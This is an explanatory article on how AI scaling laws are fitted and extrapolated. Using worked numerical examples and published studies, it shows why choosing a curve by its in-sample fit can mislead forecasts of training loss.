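# Extrapolating AI scaling laws: how choosing a curve by its fit misleads forecasts

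## Scaling laws and the steps from a fit to a forecast

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to the results of small AI training runs and use to predict the results of larger ones. They do this mostly because of cost. A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of training data beforehand, based on cheaper experiments.

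One example is Delphi, a set of language models that the open development project Marin released in 2026. Marin trained small models using 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations each and fitted a curve to their results. Before a run of 10²³ operations, 333 times as many as the largest run used in the fit, the team registered a prediction of its final loss. The prediction was within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's public description of one of the smaller models.

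Such forecasts sometimes fail. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a survey that found published scaling laws hard to reproduce and those built from small models unreliable. Where a forecast goes wrong depends a good deal on how the researchers derived the curve from their runs.

### The quantities involved

A language model learns to predict the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Researchers calculate the loss in nats by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that came next, then averaging over many tokens. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% for the right token.

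Scaling laws usually have three inputs. Parameters (N) are the adjustable numbers inside the network. Training tokens (D) are the tokens the network processes during training, counting repeats. Compute (C) is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs).

The formula C ≈ 6ND links training compute C, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimated that each token takes about two operations per parameter on the forward pass through the network and four on the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters. Delphi's largest model had 25 billion parameters and trained on 600 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 25 billion × 600 billion = 9 × 10²² operations, close to the stated 10²³. With compute fixed, a larger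 model has to train on fewer tokens.

### Power laws, with and without a floor

A power law is a formula of the form

L = A·x^(−a)

where L is the loss, x is one of the inputs, A is a constant that sets the height of the curve, and a is the exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls. Multiplying x by some factor always multiplies L by the same amount, wherever on the curve one starts.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted power laws to models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found exponents of 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for tokens and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters therefore cuts the loss by only about 5%, and halving the loss takes about 10,000 times more parameters (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). By the same arithmetic, halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times more compute.

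Taking logarithms of both sides gives

log L = log A − a·log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −a. On log-log axes, where each step along either axis multiplies by ten, a pure power law is therefore straight. This makes it easy to draw and tempting to extend with a ruler.

A straight line on these axes, extended far enough to the right, reaches a loss arbitrarily close to zero. But no model can predict text perfectly, because text is not perfectly predictable. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the line in their data, but they wrote that performance must flatten out before reaching zero loss.

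The usual repair is to add a constant:

L = E + A·x^(−a)

Here E is the floor, also called the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited resources. The part above the floor, L − E, is the excess loss. It still follows a pure power law, so plotting log(L − E) against log x gives a straight line. Plotting log L against log x gives a curve whose slope at any point is −a·(L − E)/L, the exponent times the share of the loss that lies above the floor. The slope is −a/2 where the excess makes up half the loss, and −a/8 where it makes up an eighth, by which point the curve is nearly flat.

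Nobody observes E directly, so it has to be estimated along with the other parameters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that an error in this floor distorts the estimate of the exponent. Leaving the floor out has a more predictable effect. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a web page that lets readers refit the results of further training on Delphi models, includes a straight-line fit without the floor for comparison and notes that it gives too low a loss at very large compute.

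### The additive formula

Most language-model forecasts have to deal with model size and data at once. The best-known formula for this comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, a DeepMind study that trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit |
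|---|---|---|
| L | predicted loss, in nats | the output |
| N, D | parameters and training tokens | the inputs |
| E | the floor: the loss of an ideal predictor of the text | 1.69 |
| A, a | size of the penalty for having a finite model, and how fast it shrinks as N grows | 406.4 and 0.34 |
| B, b | size of the penalty for finite training, and how fast it shrinks as D grows | 410.7 and 0.28 |

The study's own large model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94 nats, of which 1.69 is the floor, 0.08 comes from the model's limited size and 0.16 from the limited data (the parts are rounded). Doubling both N and D would quadruple the compute and cut the loss above the floor by roughly a fifth, but it would cut the total loss by only about 2.4%, because the floor makes up most of it.

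The two-input formula reduces to the one-input version when developers split each compute budget optimally between N and D. Zhao shows this by fixing the product of N and D, and therefore the compute C, and finding the split at which the same small percentage increase in either would lower the loss equally. The best N then grows as C^(b/(a+b)) and the best D as C^(a/(a+b)). At these values, both penalties shrink as C^(−ab/(a+b)), so they merge into a single term above the floor. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, the merged exponent is about 0.15. Ten times the compute then removes about 30% of the excess loss, and halving the excess takes roughly 90 times the compute.

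Scaling laws are less general than the word "law" suggests. Zhao describes them as regularities within one family of experiments, in which the network design, data mix and training procedure stay comparable from run to run. Zhao and Ren (2026) point out in *Foundations of the Scaling Law* that new data or a new procedure can change both the floor and the slope. Even within one family, they treat the power law as only the middle part of the curve. Before it, the curve is on a plateau because the model has seen too little data to do better than a best guess, and after it, the curve levels off at the floor.

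### Inside and outside the fitted runs

Each training run supplies one data point. Fitting means adjusting the formula's constants until the curve passes as close as possible to the points, and the remaining gap is the in-sample error. Statisticians also call this training error, but it is different from the network's training loss. Researchers measure the gap in various ways. Hoffmann and colleagues compared the logarithms of predicted and observed loss, using a measure that keeps a few outliers from dominating the fit.

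The fitting range is the span of compute that the runs cover, which for Delphi is 3 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Predicting the loss of a new run at 10²⁰ would be interpolation, because known results on both sides constrain the curve. Delphi's forecast for a run at 10²³ was extrapolation, since all the fitted runs used less compute. The fitted runs span a factor of 100, and the forecast went a further factor of 333 beyond them. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the curve therefore lay outside the fitting range, where in-sample error doesn't measure the fit.

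### Seven steps

Forecasting what AI will be able to do by a certain year takes seven steps, and forecasting loss alone takes only the first five. In *Predict before you train*, Uslu, Nachman and Ré (2026) took the first six steps with models that classify jets, the sprays of particles from collisions in a particle collider.

1. Collect runs. Uslu and colleagues had 136 points across ten compute budgets. At each point they tried several learning rates (the size of the adjustments during training) and several random starting points, and kept the run with the lowest loss. If the tuning is better at some sizes than at others, the curve will mix up the effect of tuning with the effect of scale.

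2. List candidate forms. The functional form is the type of formula before anyone has set its constants. Sums of power laws are the most common, according to Sengupta, Goel and Chakraborty (2025), in *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?*, a survey of over 50 papers. If the real curve bends in a way that no form on the list can follow, better fitting will not help.

3. Set the constants. A search algorithm does this by driving down the in-sample error. Very different constants can fit almost equally well: the floor for the jet models could lie anywhere between 0 and about 0.2 with hardly any change in the quality of the fit.

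4. Choose a form. Goodness of fit is the usual check, though some teams have also argued for their formulas on theoretical grounds. The choice can matter a lot. When *Skaling* (2026) compared several formulas on 112 expensive runs, after fitting them only to cheaper ones, the best general formula missed by 0.6% on average and the additive formula by nearly four times as much. The danger is that a form wins on the cheap runs because of details that do not carry over to the expensive ones.

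5. Extrapolate. This is just a matter of putting a larger N and D into the formula. Uslu and colleagues did so for five models that they trained afterwards, on up to 113 times the largest budget in the fit, and every prediction was within 1% of the measured loss. A small error in the exponent grows with distance, however, and a change of training procedure on the way up can move the curve itself.

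6. Convert loss into test scores. Few people outside a laboratory care about nats. Marin added a second stage for Delphi, which forecasts the probabilities that a model will give to correct answers and then uses an S-shaped curve, fitted to other developers' models, to turn those into scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics. Errors at the first stage pass into the second, and Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, found that fitting scores directly to the training budget extrapolated better than a two-stage method.

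7. Attach a date. Somebody has to assume when a developer will spend the compute in question. The spending can come late, or early, and training methods will have changed by then.

### Scaling laws and trends over time

A scaling law uses compute, parameters or data to predict what a run of that size would achieve with the same methods, whereas a capability trend uses the date to predict performance. The best-known example of a capability trend is the time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR based on how long a person would need for the tasks that a model can finish. Forecasters plot it against the models' release dates.

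A scaling law gives a trend over time if we assume a growth rate for compute. If the compute in the largest runs grows g-fold every year from today's figure, C₀, then after t years it is C₀·g^t and the excess loss is A·C₀^(−a)·g^(−at). The power law in compute thus becomes an exponential decay in time. For example, if compute quadrupled every year and the exponent a were 0.15, the excess loss would fall by about 19% a year.

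But methods also improve. If better methods make each operation h times as effective every year, the excess falls as though compute were growing by g × h, and we can't tell from the dates alone how much each factor contributed. One such improvement came after Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers had been building their models too large and training them on too little data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting this balance had the same effect as multiplying compute by between 1.75, for models the size of GPT-2, and 4, for models the size of Google's PaLM.

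A scaling law and a capability trend can therefore fail separately. If investors lose patience and budgets stop growing, the trend will bend even though the scaling law is still exactly right. A new training method that arrives on schedule may keep the trend going while making every scaling law fitted to the old method out of date. A delay in training affects only the trend. Marin has also forecast the loss of a 535-billion-parameter model from four smaller runs, and Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, have been checking that forecast as training goes on. If the machines stood idle for a month, the loss forecast would be just as accurate, but a forecast of what the model could do by a given date would be off by a month.

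## Why the curve that fits best may forecast badly

Most teams comparing several functional forms keep the one with the lowest in-sample error. That error has two weaknesses as a guide to forecasts. Adding terms to a formula never raises it, even when the terms are useless, and it measures the fit only on runs the team has already completed. A small example with invented runs shows both weaknesses.

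### Four runs and four formulas

Suppose the true relation between compute x, in some convenient unit, and loss is

L = 2 + 2x^(−0.25)

The floor is then 2 nats, and every tenfold increase in compute removes about 44% of the excess loss. A researcher who does not know this trains four models, at x = 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and measures their losses with no noise: 4.000, 3.125, 2.632 and 2.356. The researcher wants to forecast the loss at x = 1,000,000, where the true value is 2.06.

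Let z = log₁₀ x. The runs are then at z = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the forecast is at z = 6. The researcher tries a straight line, a quadratic and a cubic in z, and a power law without a floor. She fits the constants of each curve by least squares, choosing those that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between curve and points.

The straight line can be fitted by hand from the average z, 1.5, and the average loss, 3.028. Multiplying each loss by its run's signed distance from the average z and summing the products gives −2.713. The squared distances sum to 5, so the slope is −2.713/5 = −0.5425. The line is L = 3.842 − 0.5425z, which gives fitted losses of 3.842, 3.299, 2.757 and 2.214. The gaps between the actual and fitted losses are 0.158, −0.175, −0.124 and 0.141. Their squares sum to 0.0910, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of the average square, is 0.151 nats. At z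 = 6 the line gives a loss of 0.59.

The other fits are:

- quadratic: L = 3.9916 − 0.9914z + 0.1496z²
- cubic: L = 4 − 1.12275z + 0.27538z² − 0.02794z³
- power law without a floor, fitted as a straight line to the logarithm of the loss: L = 3.863·x^(−0.0764)

| Formula | Constants | In-sample RMSE | Forecast at x = 10⁶ | Size of the miss | Forecast at x = 10⁹ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line in z | 2 | 0.151 | 0.59 | 1.48 | −1.04 |
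| Power law, no floor | 2 | 0.106 | 1.34 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Quadratic in z | 3 | 0.019 | 3.43 | 1.37 | 7.19 |
| Cubic in z | 4 | 0 | 1.14 | 0.92 | −4.17 |
| True curve | | | 2.06 | | 2.01 |

All four forecasts are bad, and because the data contain no noise, the error in each comes entirely from using the wrong form. The quadratic reaches its lowest point at about x = 2,000, just past the last run, and then climbs, which would mean that extra compute makes models worse. The cubic looks sensible up to about the same point, then bends the other way and falls faster and faster.

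However, forecasts do not get steadily worse as the fit improves. At x = 10⁶, the cubic beats the quadratic, and the power law without a floor comes closest, although it ranks third of the four on in-sample error. At x = 10⁹, the three polynomials do get worse with each added term. Readers could not predict any of this from the in-sample errors. Those errors cannot even distinguish the cubic from the true form, a power law with a floor, which has three constants, also passes through all four points, and forecasts 2.06 exactly.

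The pattern of the gaps is sometimes more informative than their size. The measured losses lie above the straight line at both ends and below it in the middle, as expected when the fitted curve lacks a bend. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) found a pattern of this kind in real training runs. A single power law predicted too low a loss for small runs and too high a loss for large ones, and it extrapolated poorly. A formula with two power-law regimes removed the pattern, with an exponent of about 0.21 in the steep regime and 0.03 in the gradual one.

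Sometimes a curve fits badly enough to raise suspicion. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models, all trained on 300 billion tokens, with and without a floor. Leaving out the floor changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two and the mean squared error by almost a factor of ten. In the four-point example, leaving out the floor cuts the exponent from 0.25 to 0.076. But the quadratic's largest gap there is only 0.025 nats, and if repeated runs differed by 0.02 nats by chance, nobody would notice a problem with the fit.

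### Why an extra term never hurts the fit

The cubic was bound to get a perfect score. Basis functions are the building blocks of a formula, and the quadratic has the same ones as the straight line, plus z². Setting the coefficient of z² to zero gives the line, so least squares gives a different curve only if that lowers the error. Likewise, adding a term to any formula cannot raise the smallest possible error, because the new set of curves includes all the old ones.

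In the example, the sum of squared gaps falls from 0.0910 for the line to 0.0014 for the quadratic and zero for the cubic. A cubic has four constants, so it can pass through any four losses at different values of x, even if the losses are random.

A longer formula is guaranteed to fit at least as well as a shorter one only when it contains the shorter one, both fits minimise the same measure of error, and the search algorithm finds the best constants. The last condition often fails for the curved formulas in scaling work. *Learning Learning Curves* describes such fits as brittle because the result depends on the starting constants. *Skaling* found that search algorithms can stop too early on the nearly flat error surface. A longer formula can then score worse than a shorter one because the search missed its best constants.

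### The optimism of in-sample error

Training the same model again from a different random starting point gives a slightly different loss. A fitted curve slightly follows this noise in the original runs. The same noise will not recur in new runs, so the curve's error on them is larger than its error on the runs used to fit it. Statisticians call the difference optimism.

Its size has a simple formula. Take n runs whose losses carry independent noise with variance s², and fit a formula with d terms by least squares. Suppose first that the formula can match the true curve. The fit absorbs a share d/n of the noise, which leaves an expected in-sample squared error of s²(1 − d/n). Now repeat every run at the same compute. The new noise contributes s² in full, and the distortion that the old noise left in the curve adds ds²/n, for a total of s²(1 + d/n). Subtracting one from the other gives

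expected error on fresh data at the same inputs − expected in-sample error = 2ds²/n

If the formula cannot match the true curve, the misfit adds the same amount to both errors and drops out of the difference.

With ten runs, four terms and a noise level of s = 0.02 nats, the expected mean squared error corresponds to an RMSE of about 0.015 nats in-sample and about 0.024 nats on repeated runs. With as many terms as runs, the expected in-sample error is zero at any noise level, but the expected mean squared error on repeated runs is 2s².

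*Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) gives a more general version that covers any fitting procedure. It replaces the number of terms, d, with the procedure's degrees of freedom, which measure how closely each fitted value follows its own observation. They are calculated by summing the covariances between each fitted value and its observation, then dividing by s². When the researcher fixes the terms in advance, the degrees of freedom equal d.

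A fitted curve has more degrees of freedom than terms when the researcher uses the data to decide which terms to include. Tibshirani simulated this with 20 observations and ten candidate variables, repeating the experiment 100 times. The simulation used best subset selection, which tries combinations of variables and keeps the one that fits best after a penalty for each variable. When the procedure kept slightly under three variables on average, it used about nine degrees of freedom. Counting only the terms in the final formula would have underestimated the optimism by a factor of about three.

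In a more extreme example from Tibshirani, the data are pure noise, with 100 observations and 100 unrelated candidate variables. At one penalty setting, the procedure keeps about 32 variables on average, and the search adds nearly 50 more degrees of freedom. The procedure selects variables that happen to correlate with the noise, and least squares then fits them without shrinking their coefficients. The lasso also selects variables but shrinks their coefficients towards zero, and its degrees of freedom equal only the average number of variables it keeps.

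A team that tries a dozen functional forms on the same runs and publishes the best one is also searching. This search probably adds much less overfitting than the searches in Tibshirani's simulations, because smooth falling curves resemble each other far more than 100 unrelated variables do. The amount is hard to calculate without knowing which forms the team rejected, and few readers will know that.

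### What AIC and BIC correct

Two standard scores try to make up for the advantage of longer formulas. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) starts from the likelihood, the probability that the fitted formula assigns to the observed data, and adds a penalty for each constant:

AIC = −2 ln(likelihood) + 2k

where k is the number of constants. The formula with the lowest score wins. If the noise is normally distributed with a known variance s², this amounts to the sum of squared gaps divided by s², plus 2k. Multiplying by s²/n turns it into the in-sample squared error plus 2ks²/n, which is the optimism formula again. AIC is thus an estimate of the error on fresh runs at the old inputs.

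The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k ln n, which is a heavier penalty when there are eight or more runs. Van Ommen, in *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ*, explains that people use BIC to find the most probable model and AIC to find the model that will predict best. Neither score accounts for a search through many forms if k counts only the constants in the chosen one.

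Neither score tests the curve outside the fitting range. AIC evaluates a fit on "new output data, but old input data", in van Ommen's words. In the four-point example, that means training the same four models again. The researcher would get the same four losses, so the cubic would fit them perfectly.

Someone who did not know that the data were noiseless would have to assume a noise level s to calculate AIC. At s = 0.01 nats, the cubic scores 8, the quadratic about 20, and the two-constant formulas in the hundreds, so AIC selects the cubic, which forecasts a loss of 1.14 at x = 10⁶. At s = 0.05, the cubic still scores 8 but the quadratic scores 6.6, so AIC selects the quadratic and the forecast rises to 3.43. BIC selects the same curves. Changing the assumed noise level therefore triples the predicted loss, and neither criterion shows that either forecast is wrong.

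AIC and BIC do better if the list of candidates includes the power law with a floor. That form scores 6 at both noise levels, the best score each time, though at s = 0.05 it beats the quadratic by only about half a point. AIC and BIC can pick a good form from a list, as far as the data from the runs allow, but they can't show that a list contains no good form.

Statisticians have tried to adapt AIC to distant inputs. Van Ommen keeps half of the usual penalty and replaces the other half with a quantity that depends on where the prediction is. For the straight line in the example, that quantity is 1 at the centre of the data and 17.2 at x = 10⁶, whereas ordinary AIC would use 2 everywhere. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2020), in *Assessing prediction error at interpolation and extrapolation points*, argue that neither AIC nor K-fold cross-validation can measure error at specified points outside the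 data, and they derive a replacement. K-fold cross-validation repeatedly hides a random part of the data and predicts it from the rest. Both corrections account for noise causing larger errors farther from the data, but their derivations assume that the candidate formula can represent the true relationship. Neither would have repaired the forecasts in the table, where the noise is zero and the form is wrong.

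### The scale on which errors count

A team also has to choose whether to measure gaps on the raw or the logarithmic scale. On the raw scale, a gap is a difference in nats. On the logarithmic scale, it is a difference between the logarithms of two losses, which is close to a percentage difference when the gap is small. A gap of 0.1 nats is 2.5% of a loss of 4.000 but 4.2% of a loss of 2.356, so the logarithmic scale gives relatively more weight to runs with low loss, which are usually the most expensive.

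Measuring error on a logarithmic scale instead of a raw one can reverse the ranking of two curves. For example, two curves might each pass exactly through three of the four points, with curve P 0.20 too high at x = 1 and curve Q 0.15 too high at x = 1,000. Q has the lower RMSE on the raw scale, 0.075 against 0.100. But P fits better on the logarithmic scale, where it misses by 4.9% and Q by 6.2%.

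The scale used for fitting also changes the constants of a single formula. The table's power law without a floor was fitted to log loss. Fitting the same formula to the raw losses lowers its raw RMSE from 0.106 to 0.101 but raises its RMSE on the logarithmic scale from 0.034 to 0.036, because each fit minimizes the error on its own scale. Refitting also moves the forecast at x = 10⁶ from 1.34 to 1.28, which is further from the truth.

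Logarithmic fitting may help with forecasts more generally. Van den Oudenhoven (2025), in the Delft bachelor's thesis *How does scaling a learning curve influence the curve fitting process?*, fitted one exponential formula to the raw error rate, its logarithm or its exponential, for 24 types of classifier on many datasets. The thesis scored every fit on the raw error rate at points left out of the fit. Fitting the logarithm gave the lowest error most often for 23 of the 24 classifiers; for decision trees, it did so on 61 of 72 datasets. Van den Oudenhoven suggests that the logarithm gave more weight to the later, flatter part of the curve, which most resembles what comes next. But the thesis tested only one formula, and its score combined interpolation and extrapolation errors, so the size of the benefit for extrapolation alone is unclear.

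Language-model studies already commonly use a logarithmic scale. In *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling laws, most of the studies that state an error measure use the logarithm of the loss, often with the Huber measure. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) defines the Huber penalty for a gap of z between two logarithms as z²/2 up to a threshold δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) beyond it. With δ = 0.001, any gap larger than about 0.1% is past the threshold, where the penalty for a 2% miss is about twice that for a 1% miss, rather than four times as under squared error. Researchers use logarithms partly for convenience. *Skaling* fitted every formula to the logarithm of the loss, as Hoffmann and colleagues had done, because this copes better with constants as different in size as 400 and 0.3.

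*(Mis)Fitting* reports that many papers don't state their error measure, which makes it risky to compare how well their formulas fit. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) adds that least squares on logarithms does not give the best constants for raw error, and that assuming normally distributed raw errors is doubtful when a loss cannot go below zero. Neither the raw nor the logarithmic scale is correct in general, but a fair comparison has to use the same one for every formula.

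### Forms that fit and forms that predict

Machine-learning researchers compared formulas this way long before language models. A learning curve shows how a model's error changes with the number of training examples, and people extrapolate it to decide whether collecting more data is worth the cost. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (Mohr and van Rijn, 2022) distinguishes the best-fitting formula, which follows the known points most closely, from the best-predictive formula, which most accurately predicts the error on large training sets when fitted to small ones. Mohr and van Rijn credit the distinction to Gu and colleagues, who compared formulas on eight datasets.

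The studies that Viering and Loog reviewed reached different conclusions partly because they tested different things. One fitted several forms to decision-tree results on 121 datasets and scored them only on the points used for fitting. At least one form fitted well in 86 cases. An exponential with a floor had the lowest error in 64 of these, and a power law with a floor in 13. Gu and colleagues tested extrapolation, and the power law with a floor did best overall. In a third study, a plain logarithm fitted best, but the author doubted the result because the fit concentrated on the early part of the curve and the power law with a floor was not among the candidates. A logarithm also cannot hold indefinitely, because it eventually predicts an error rate below zero.

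Viering and Loog concluded that no single formula suits all learning curves. They recommend trying several and holding back part of the curve's data to test them, because a formula can overfit a learning curve just as a network can overfit its training set.

Mohr, Viering and colleagues (2023), in *LCDB 1.0*, then made the comparison at a much larger scale, with 20 classification algorithms on 246 datasets and 16 forms. One of the 16 was a baseline with a single constant, which predicts that the error rate will stay at its last observed value. For every curve, they ranked the forms from 1 (best) to 16, once by error on the fitted points and once by error at the largest available training set.

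| Form (x is the training-set size) | Constants | Average rank on fitted points | Average rank on forecasts from the first 5% of the data | Average rank on forecasts from the first 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (ab + cx^d)/(b + x^d) | 4 | 2.64 | 6.91 | 5.59 |
| a − b(x + d)^(−c) | 4 | 3.28 | 6.48 | 5.65 |
| exp(a + b/x + c ln x) | 3 | 7.04 | 9.48 | 8.20 |
| Power law with a floor | 3 | 7.67 | 7.41 | 7.34 |
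| b − a/ln x | 2 | 11.25 | 6.82 | 9.29 |
| Repeat the last value | 1 | 15.58 | 7.27 | 5.16 |

Forms with more constants mostly rank higher on the fitted points, as expected from the argument about extra terms. The form at the top of the table leads the power law with a floor by five ranks on the fitted points, but by only half a rank when the forecast starts from 5% of the data. The two-constant form b − a/ln x ranks eleventh of 16 on the fitted points but has the second-best average rank on those forecasts.

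The baseline fits worst of all, yet only two forms, both with four constants, rank above it across all the forecasts, and it ranks first in forecasts from 80% of the data. That makes sense because the full dataset is only 1.25 times as large as 80% of it, and many error curves have nearly flattened by then. The baseline would also have done well in the four-point example, where repeating the last loss, 2.356, misses the true loss at x = 10⁶ by 0.29, less than half the miss of the best fitted formula in the table.

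Extra constants sometimes help. The best four-constant formulas did well on both the points used for fitting and the forecasts, and Mohr and colleagues recommend them over the two- and three-constant formulas that most earlier studies used. They also warn that fitting problems may have affected their results.

Some curves fit none of these forms well. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), which extends the same database, shows that fitting error grows the further a curve departs from a smooth, steady decline. A four-constant form can follow a curve with a sudden transition, but it cannot reproduce a temporary rise in the curve as data are added.

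A formula that predicts scores well can still lead to a bad decision about how much data to collect. *How Much More Data Do I Need?* (2022) compared formulas for estimating how many labelled examples an image-recognition system needs to reach a target score. An arctangent curve predicted scores most accurately, and on classification datasets its error was often half that of the power law. But using it to decide how much data to collect could lead to gathering up to five times too much on three well-known image datasets, and over ten times too much on a driving task. The power law usually underestimated the amount needed.

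Because the curve is nearly flat here, a small error in the predicted loss causes a large error in the predicted budget. In the four-point example, the true loss reaches 2.10 at x = 160,000. A forecast that is 0.02 nats too high in that region reaches 2.10 only at x = 390,625, where the true loss is 2.08. The 1% error in the loss makes the predicted budget 144% too large.

Theory can narrow the list of forms, but the runs alone rarely show which theory is right. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, models learning as the gradual mastery of separate situations. The unmastered share falls exponentially if all situations are equally common, and as a power law if a few are common and most are rare. Novikov also derives power laws with the same exponent from other mechanisms, and notes that a power law and an exponential look different only over a wide range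 of data. A good fit over a narrow range is therefore weak evidence for the mechanism that would justify extending the curve. The same difficulty arises in choosing between an exponential and a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off, for METR's time horizons.

Error bars do not help much with this. Mohr and van Rijn distinguish uncertainty about the predicted value, the constants, and whether the form itself is appropriate. Range estimates cover the predicted value only if the true curve belongs to the chosen form. They point out that with no noise, the usual ranges shrink to zero width everywhere, as if the prediction were certain, even if it is wrong. They knew of no method that deals explicitly with uncertainty about the form. Their best suggestion was to reduce the noise until the observed points are practically exact, then reject any form that cannot pass through all of them. In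 the four-point example, this would eliminate the straight line, the quadratic and the power law without a floor, and leave the cubic.

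## Why curves that fit equally well diverge outside the data

Measured losses are always noisy, so a researcher can't reject a curve for missing each run by one percent. Several curves usually fit within the noise, but their predictions diverge outside the fitting range. One cause is that noise in the runs tilts and bends the fitted curve, which shifts its predictions more the farther they are from the data. The other is that the constants in a formula can compensate for each other. Very different values of the constants can therefore predict nearly the same losses for the runs a team already has, but different losses for the run it wants to forecast.

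### How distance amplifies noise

Suppose each loss carries independent noise with standard deviation s, and a researcher fits a straight line to n runs by least squares. Let z be the logarithm of compute. The variance of the fitted line at a point z₀ is

s²(1/n + (z₀ − mean)²/Szz)

where the mean is the average z of the runs and Szz is the sum of their squared distances from it. The first term is the uncertainty about the height of the line at the centre of the data. The second is the uncertainty about its slope, which matters more the further out one looks.

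The four runs in the earlier example are at z = 0, 1, 2 and 3, so their mean is 1.5 and Szz is 5. A forecast at z = 6 is 4.5 from the mean, so its variance is s²(0.25 + 20.25/5) = 4.30s². The standard deviation is therefore about 2.1s, and nearly all of the variance comes from uncertainty in the slope.

Longer formulas amplify the noise far more. The table gives the standard deviation of the fitted curve as a multiple of s.

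| Position z | Compute x | Line | Quadratic | Cubic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (centre of the runs) | 32 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 (largest run) | 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 8.3 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 2.1 | 9.7 | 62 |
| 9 | 1,000,000,000 | 3.4 | 28 | 304 |

At the centre of the data and at the largest run, no curve's prediction is noisier than a single measurement, and the three formulas look about equally trustworthy. One step beyond the largest run, the cubic's prediction is seven times as noisy as the line's.

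A least-squares forecast is a weighted sum of the measured losses. At z = 6, the weights on the four runs are −1.1, −0.2, 0.7 and 1.6 for the line and −10, 36, −45 and 20 for the cubic. Both sets add up to 1, but the cubic's weights are much larger, so the same measurement error changes its forecast more. An error of 0.01 nats in the third run moves the line's forecast by 0.007 nats and the cubic's by 0.45. The factor of 62 is the square root of the sum of the cubic's squared weights.

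These figures assume that the formula can match the true curve. With s = 0.02 nats, the line's forecast at z = 6 has a standard deviation of 0.04 nats, but the line missed the true loss there by 1.48 nats even when the data had no noise. Adding terms reduces this kind of error but multiplies the effect of noise on the forecast, so a long formula's forecast can be too uncertain to use.

The variance formula also shows how to reduce the noise in the line's forecast. Training each of the four models four times would halve it, to about 1.04s. Adding one run at z = 4 instead would cut it to 1.34s. Moving the two middle runs to the ends would cut it to 1.58s, but a team with runs at only two sizes cannot tell whether the curve bends. *Small-Scale Experiments* recommends a few well-separated sizes and, in its own test, fits to two and checks the result on a third. It adds that errors near the centre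 of the range have the least influence on a forecast, so a team can tune those models less carefully.

Published studies often have little data. *(Mis)Fitting* found that most papers that state how many points they fitted used fewer than 50. It also found that researchers have no agreed limit on how far to project a scaling law.

### Floors and exponents that compensate for each other

In the four-point example, the true curve was 2 + 2x^(−0.25). An alternative curve, 1.8 + 2.146x^(−0.1995), has a lower floor and an exponent closer to zero.

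| Compute x | 2 + 2x^(−0.25) | 1.8 + 2.146x^(−0.1995) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.000 | 3.946 | −1.4% |
| 10 | 3.125 | 3.156 | +1.0% |
| 100 | 2.632 | 2.656 | +0.9% |
| 1,000 | 2.356 | 2.341 | −0.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.063 | 1.936 | −6.2% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2.011 | 1.834 | −8.8% |

The two curves differ by less than 1.4% at each of the four runs. If the losses had 1% noise, a researcher who chose the better-fitting curve would pick the wrong one about one time in six, or nearly one time in three with 2% noise.

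The difference is larger when measured in compute. The true curve reaches a loss of 2.1 at x = 160,000 and the other curve at about 19,000, an eightfold gap that grows to more than fiftyfold at a loss of 2.05. The other curve reaches 2.0 at about 147,000, but the true curve never does.

The curves agree at the runs because the data mostly determine the height and steepness of the loss curve. The steepness, or loss removed per unit of ln x, is the exponent times the excess loss. In the middle of the fitting range, that is 0.25 × 0.843 = 0.211 for the true curve and 0.1995 × 1.077 = 0.215 for the other. The other curve's lower floor leaves more excess loss, but its smaller exponent keeps the steepness nearly the same. The two can be distinguished only by their bend, which four noisy points measure poorly.

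A 1% error in one run can determine whether the fitted curve ever reaches a loss of 2.1. Subtracting neighbouring losses cancels the floor, and when runs are equally spaced on a logarithmic scale, the ratio of the differences gives the exponent. The loss falls by 0.492 from x = 10 to 100 and by 0.277 from 100 to 1,000. The ratio, 0.562, is 10^(−0.25), so the exponent is 0.25, and the floor of 2 follows. If the last run came out 1% too high, the same arithmetic would give an exponent of 0.29 and a floor of 2.11, so the curve would not reach 2.1 at any budget. If the last run came out 1% too low, the exponent would be 0.21, the floor would be 1.86, and the curve would reach 2.1 at about x = 24,000.

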